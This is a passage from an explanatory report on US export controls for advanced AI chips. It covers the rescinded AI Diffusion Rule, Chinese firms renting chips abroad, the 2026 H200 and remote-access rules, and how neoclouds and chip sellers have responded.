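The neocloud could apply for national VEU status instead, which would allow 40,000 H100s in Malaysia from the start. It would face the same security conditions as the hyperscaler but, being smaller, would have far less revenue to pay for them. An ordinary license would avoid those conditions, and the rule's explanation says that BIS would normally approve applications from tier 1 companies. The operative text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), is less clear about whether BIS would stop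 approving such a company's applications once Malaysia reached its cap.

A Malaysian neocloud cannot become a universal VEU, however many chips it owns or however well it guards them. It can seek national VEU status, but because it is based in tier 2, this also requires an arrangement between its government and the United States. It would have to show BIS that it could verify the chips had not left Malaysia, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Alternatively, it could apply for an ordinary license and use a fifth of Malaysia's allocation on one data center. If other companies had already used up the allocation, BIS would refuse the license.

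The Malaysian company would face a similar problem abroad. To open a large data center in Japan, it would need another national VEU approval or a license, while a Japanese competitor could generally buy the same chips without either.

Where a company was headquartered therefore made the biggest difference. A Malaysian company as large as Google would also have been ineligible for universal status. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, would have had slightly more freedom than an American hyperscaler, because it would not have had to keep half of its compute in the United States.

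A company's size was the second factor, because the universal limits were percentages of its total computing power. With its end-2025 fleet of 852,000 H100-equivalents, CoreWeave could have put nearly 60,000 in Malaysia. In this respect, it looks much more like a hyperscaler than like the emerging neoclouds with a few thousand chips.

### The dispute over who would benefit

BIS wanted American AI technology to spread, but under supervision. It thought foreign companies needed large numbers of chips to get the full benefit of AI, and that US developers might have to build big clusters abroad to keep their lead. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Trusted operators offered a way to address both concerns, because they could build abroad quickly but had to account for their chips and could lose their status worldwide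 if they broke the rules. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, was already a model for this. The Biden administration had supported that partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

Several companies that might have become trusted operators still objected to the rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued in January 2025 that it would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and push other countries toward Chinese suppliers. A few months earlier, Oracle had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, where the 7 percent limit gave it less room than the big three because it owned less compute.

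Nvidia's Ned Finkle complained that the rule would put American technology under bureaucratic control worldwide, including chips already common in gaming PCs. The gaming example was weak, since the rule let exporters send gaming chips to tier 2 countries without a license. Nvidia's more serious worry was commercial, because a cap on tier 2 countries would reduce its sales to hyperscalers, neoclouds and governments. If that demand moved to Google or Amazon, some of it might be met with chips those companies had designed themselves.

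Microsoft's position was more mixed. In January its president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could meet the security standards. In February he asked the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits for tier 2 countries but keep the security conditions. He argued that the limits would make customers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland doubt they could rely on American suppliers, and that they might turn to China. The argument was reasonable, and it also suited Microsoft, which could afford the security conditions more easily than most neoclouds.

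Much of the disagreement depends on what a Malaysian customer would do if it could not get Nvidia chips from a local company. The United States would gain some control and lose little business if the customer rented from Microsoft or Google instead, but it would lose both control and business if the customer bought from Huawei. Patel and colleagues thought the argument about Huawei was wrong. They expected total AI chip shipments to hold up fairly well as projects moved to tier 1 countries or to US hyperscalers operating abroad.

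They were much more critical of who would gain, and called the rule effectively "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They expected BIS to approve the large US hyperscalers without much trouble. According to their data, these companies already had well over half of their compute in the United States. Tier 2 neoclouds would lose business to the hyperscalers, as would landlords who had planned data centers for those neoclouds. Malaysia alone had about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under development.

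The rule's terms partly support the charge of regulatory capture. A percentage limit allows a large company more computing power than a small one, and the fixed cost of a FedRAMP-level audit is a heavier burden for a company with one data center than for a company with hundreds. But "capture" normally means that an industry has bent a regulator to its interests, and favorable terms alone do not prove that. Microsoft wanted the quantity limits removed. Patel and colleagues also expected most of the largest neoclouds to be unaffected, including CoreWeave, Nebius and even G42, which is based in tier 2. Many neoclouds were not among the likely losers, which were smaller companies and companies from countries the rule disfavored.

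### May 2025: BIS stops before the start

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also planned to replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the regulations, and a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that tracks trade regulations, still included the VEU conditions in August 2026.

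The rule never took practical effect, so nobody knows whether its caps would have pushed Malaysian customers toward Microsoft or Huawei, or how many neoclouds could have passed the security audit.

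## 2025 and 2026: chip rental abroad and the US remote-access rule

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies still needed a US license to buy Nvidia's best chips, even for data centers outside China, but they could legally rent the same chips. A company in Jakarta, for example, needed a license to ship an H100 to Shanghai, but not to let a Shanghai company use it over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a cloud fell outside its export regulations.

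*Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data center vendor Introl, describes two large rentals of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent obtained 15,000 through Datasection, a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion.

Datasection was acting as a neocloud, and Tencent is large enough to appear on most lists of hyperscalers, so their deal resembled Microsoft's with CoreWeave. Two cases are too few to show how much Chinese companies were also renting from AWS, Microsoft or Google.

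### January 2026: a bill on renting and a rule on selling

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would treat some kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports, so a cloud company could need a license to rent out a chip even if the chip stayed in place. The bill had not become law by December 4, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among pending legislation.

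In the same month, BIS made it easier to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Its default had been to refuse export licenses for these chips, but it now agreed to consider applications case by case. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

The January rule attached know-your-customer (KYC) conditions to these sales. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter has to give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. It also has to verify KYC procedures, physical security and limits on remote access. An American supplier that sells H200s to a Chinese cloud company must therefore report the cloud company's intended remote customers in those places.

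But the supplier does not run the data center and cannot cut off anyone's access. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses these chips or for what, and that sales will also help prohibited military users. It estimates that the rule's cap would allow about 890,000 chips.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying chips for use in most other countries. A Chinese cloud company thus had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where it could still rent chips.

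### Who needs a license to serve Chinese customers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this when it took effect on November 19. BIS skipped the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement.

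The new remote-access rule regulates the movement of chips rather than remote logins. A supplier needs a license to export advanced chips, move them between foreign countries or transfer them within one if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center providing a significant volume of compute to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS reviews each application case by case.

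Suppose a Japanese neocloud orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a reseller in Singapore, whose customer is a Thai company owned by a group in Shanghai.

The server maker needs a license if it knows about this plan when it sells the chips. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that has seen the neocloud's sales pitch to Chinese customers would have trouble claiming it did not know.

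The control covers indirect as well as direct access, so the Singapore reseller makes no difference. The customer's Thai address makes no difference either, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The rule's new test is where the data center's customers have their headquarters. Johnson describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centers in embargoed countries, but those shipments already needed licenses.

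If the 1,000 chips serve Japanese banks at first and the Shanghai group becomes a customer a year later, the neocloud or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. This applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the rule removes the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of US content.

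The November rule covers many more providers than the 2024 know-your-customer proposal, which applied only to US cloud companies and left out their foreign subsidiaries. Its coverage depends on the chip, so it applies to a Japanese or Malaysian neocloud as much as to Microsoft.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A "significant" volume of compute means more than 12,000,000 TPP. For H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

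That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Far fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13,000 GB300s would use up 790 million TPP, which works out to about 61,000 TPP for each of these Blackwell chips, so fewer than 200 of them reach the limit. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three racks would exceed it.

Dividing by the bit length gives the speed at 8 bits:

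12,000,000 × 10¹² ÷ 8 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

The cluster threshold in Biden's 2023 order was 10²⁰ operations per second, about 67 times the 2026 threshold. It was meant to help the government locate the few clusters suited to training the largest models, and crossing it only required filing a report. The 2026 threshold triggers a license requirement, and BIS wants it to limit both the training and the running of advanced models.

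A group of 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, so a single data center just under the threshold is too small for a frontier training run. A Chinese developer would have to rent from 14 such data centers to assemble 10,000 H100s, and training one model across them would be slow and awkward. Inference is easier to divide because each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The threshold should therefore restrict large training runs more than chatbots.

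The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid it just by spreading a customer across its own buildings. Three linked sites with 300 H100s each for Chinese customers would cross it. Hyperscalers are more exposed to this than a neocloud with one building, because they run many connected sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

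BIS is less clear about whether to add different customers together, because its explanation refers in some places to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would be well below the threshold separately but above it together. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on how aggregation works. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count customers together.

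### Checking the customer and the work

Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. This is close to the beneficial-ownership check that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, but BIS put it in an export rule instead of a cloud rule.

Checking ownership is not always enough to determine whether a license is needed, because the requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online shops and social media companies. A cloud provider could rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese video app without a license if the app used them to choose what its users watch next, but would need one if the app used them to train a large language model. Billing records don't show which job the chips are doing, so the provider would have to rely on the customer's word or on the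 imperfect methods that Heim and colleagues described.

Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license to continue. The deadline is February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. Operators that miss it "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a neocloud that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but less so to a company that is content to keep renting out its old H100s.

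### Data centers inside the United States

BIS's license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas, even though BIS applies the control to data centers "wherever located". BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

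Under this rule, a US neocloud can therefore apparently rent 10,000 H100s in Texas to a Chinese company without a license, though it would need one to supply the same service from new chips in Japan. The unfinished 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have required the neocloud to verify that customer's identity. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by treating remote access as an export.

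Treating American sites more leniently makes some sense, because US officials can inspect a building in Texas and order its operator to disconnect a customer. In Japan or Malaysia, they need another government's help or have to threaten to withhold future chips. But the powers US officials have at home are of little use if nobody has to tell them who the customer is.

### Licenses for five countries

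The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. This is meant to stop diversion, in which someone ships chips to an approved country and then smuggles them to China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that the reports are monthly and that the exempt companies file them. Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips files them.

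Suppose a US hyperscaler, a US neocloud and a neocloud based in Singapore each want to put 10,000 H100s in Malaysia.

| Company | License to bring the chips in | License to give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler | No, if the reporting terms are met | Yes |
| US neocloud | No, if the reporting terms are met | Yes |
| Singapore-based neocloud | Yes | Yes |

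The two American companies have the same legal position despite their difference in size. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's percentage limits, the smaller one would have had far less room to expand in Malaysia. The Singaporean company needs a license even if all its customers are local banks, so it may lose some of them to an American competitor that can open sooner.

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, loses the slight advantage over American companies that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given it. The 2026 exemption covers only US companies, so Nebius would need a license in Malaysia but CoreWeave would not. In Japan neither would need one for ordinary customers, because the five-country requirement depends on the chips' destination.

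### What chip sellers and lenders have done

Before the rule, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Under that limit, a neocloud with 10,000 H100s could have rented nearly 5,000 to Chinese firms, more than six times the BIS threshold.

Nvidia then warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, Morales (2026) reported on November 17 in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further and told neoclouds they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that cites two unnamed people and is summarized in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule would let a neocloud rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without a license and apply for permission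 to rent out more. A seller that cannot easily check a neocloud's customer list may find it safer to bar all Chinese customers.

Since November 19, owners have put thousands of B300s, another Nvidia Blackwell chip, up for sale. Many were meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Asian data centers are looking for American tenants instead, and B300 rental prices have fallen about 7 percent in a month. That is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though a single month of prices is weak evidence.

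Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers that customers there have already ordered. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. Neoclouds are more exposed to these pauses than hyperscalers because they depend more on borrowing. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

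China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

### Arguments over the rule

BIS mainly argues that if the United States will not let a Chinese company buy a powerful chip because it might help design weapons or run cyberattacks, the company should not be able to rent the same chip in Indonesia. Tencent's 15,000 rented Blackwells show that such rentals had become large enough to matter.

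The case for the five-country licenses depends on smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. They point out that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. The figures differ partly because China counts where a server was made, while Taiwan counts where it was shipped first, and they also include ordinary servers. But the shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests that many contain AI chips. This is decent evidence for checking shipments through those two countries, but it doesn't cover Brazil.

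Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published its evidence for each of the five countries. It also asks whether more licensing will help, or whether BIS should enforce its existing rules better. Smugglers were already breaking the law, and BIS now has more applications to review. BIS also has to enforce a rule drafted by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its own announcement (BIS, 2026).

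The sellers' reaction partly addresses the enforcement problem, because BIS does not need to inspect every neocloud if suppliers are scared enough to stop selling to risky ones. This works best on companies that buy openly from Dell or Supermicro, and least well on smugglers.

The cost to business is harder to judge. Some of the $12.58 billion may be delayed rather than lost, and chip owners that lose Chinese customers can rent to American ones, probably at a lower price. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running finished models abroad. If so, foreign neoclouds would keep part of their Chinese business, and Chinese chipmakers might gain some of the rest.

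The November rule looks odd next to the January one. BIS will consider allowing the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, where it could never get them back, but it requires a license to rent out 759 H100s in Japan, where the operator could disconnect the customer in minutes. Egan and Heim had preferred controls on cloud access over a ban for this reason. BIS could reply that rentals gave Chinese companies access to Blackwells, which it still does not want sold to them, and that a license requirement is not a ban. The strength of that reply depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

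Lawyers also dispute the rule's assertions about whether earlier data centers with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". A neocloud that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 in its defense.
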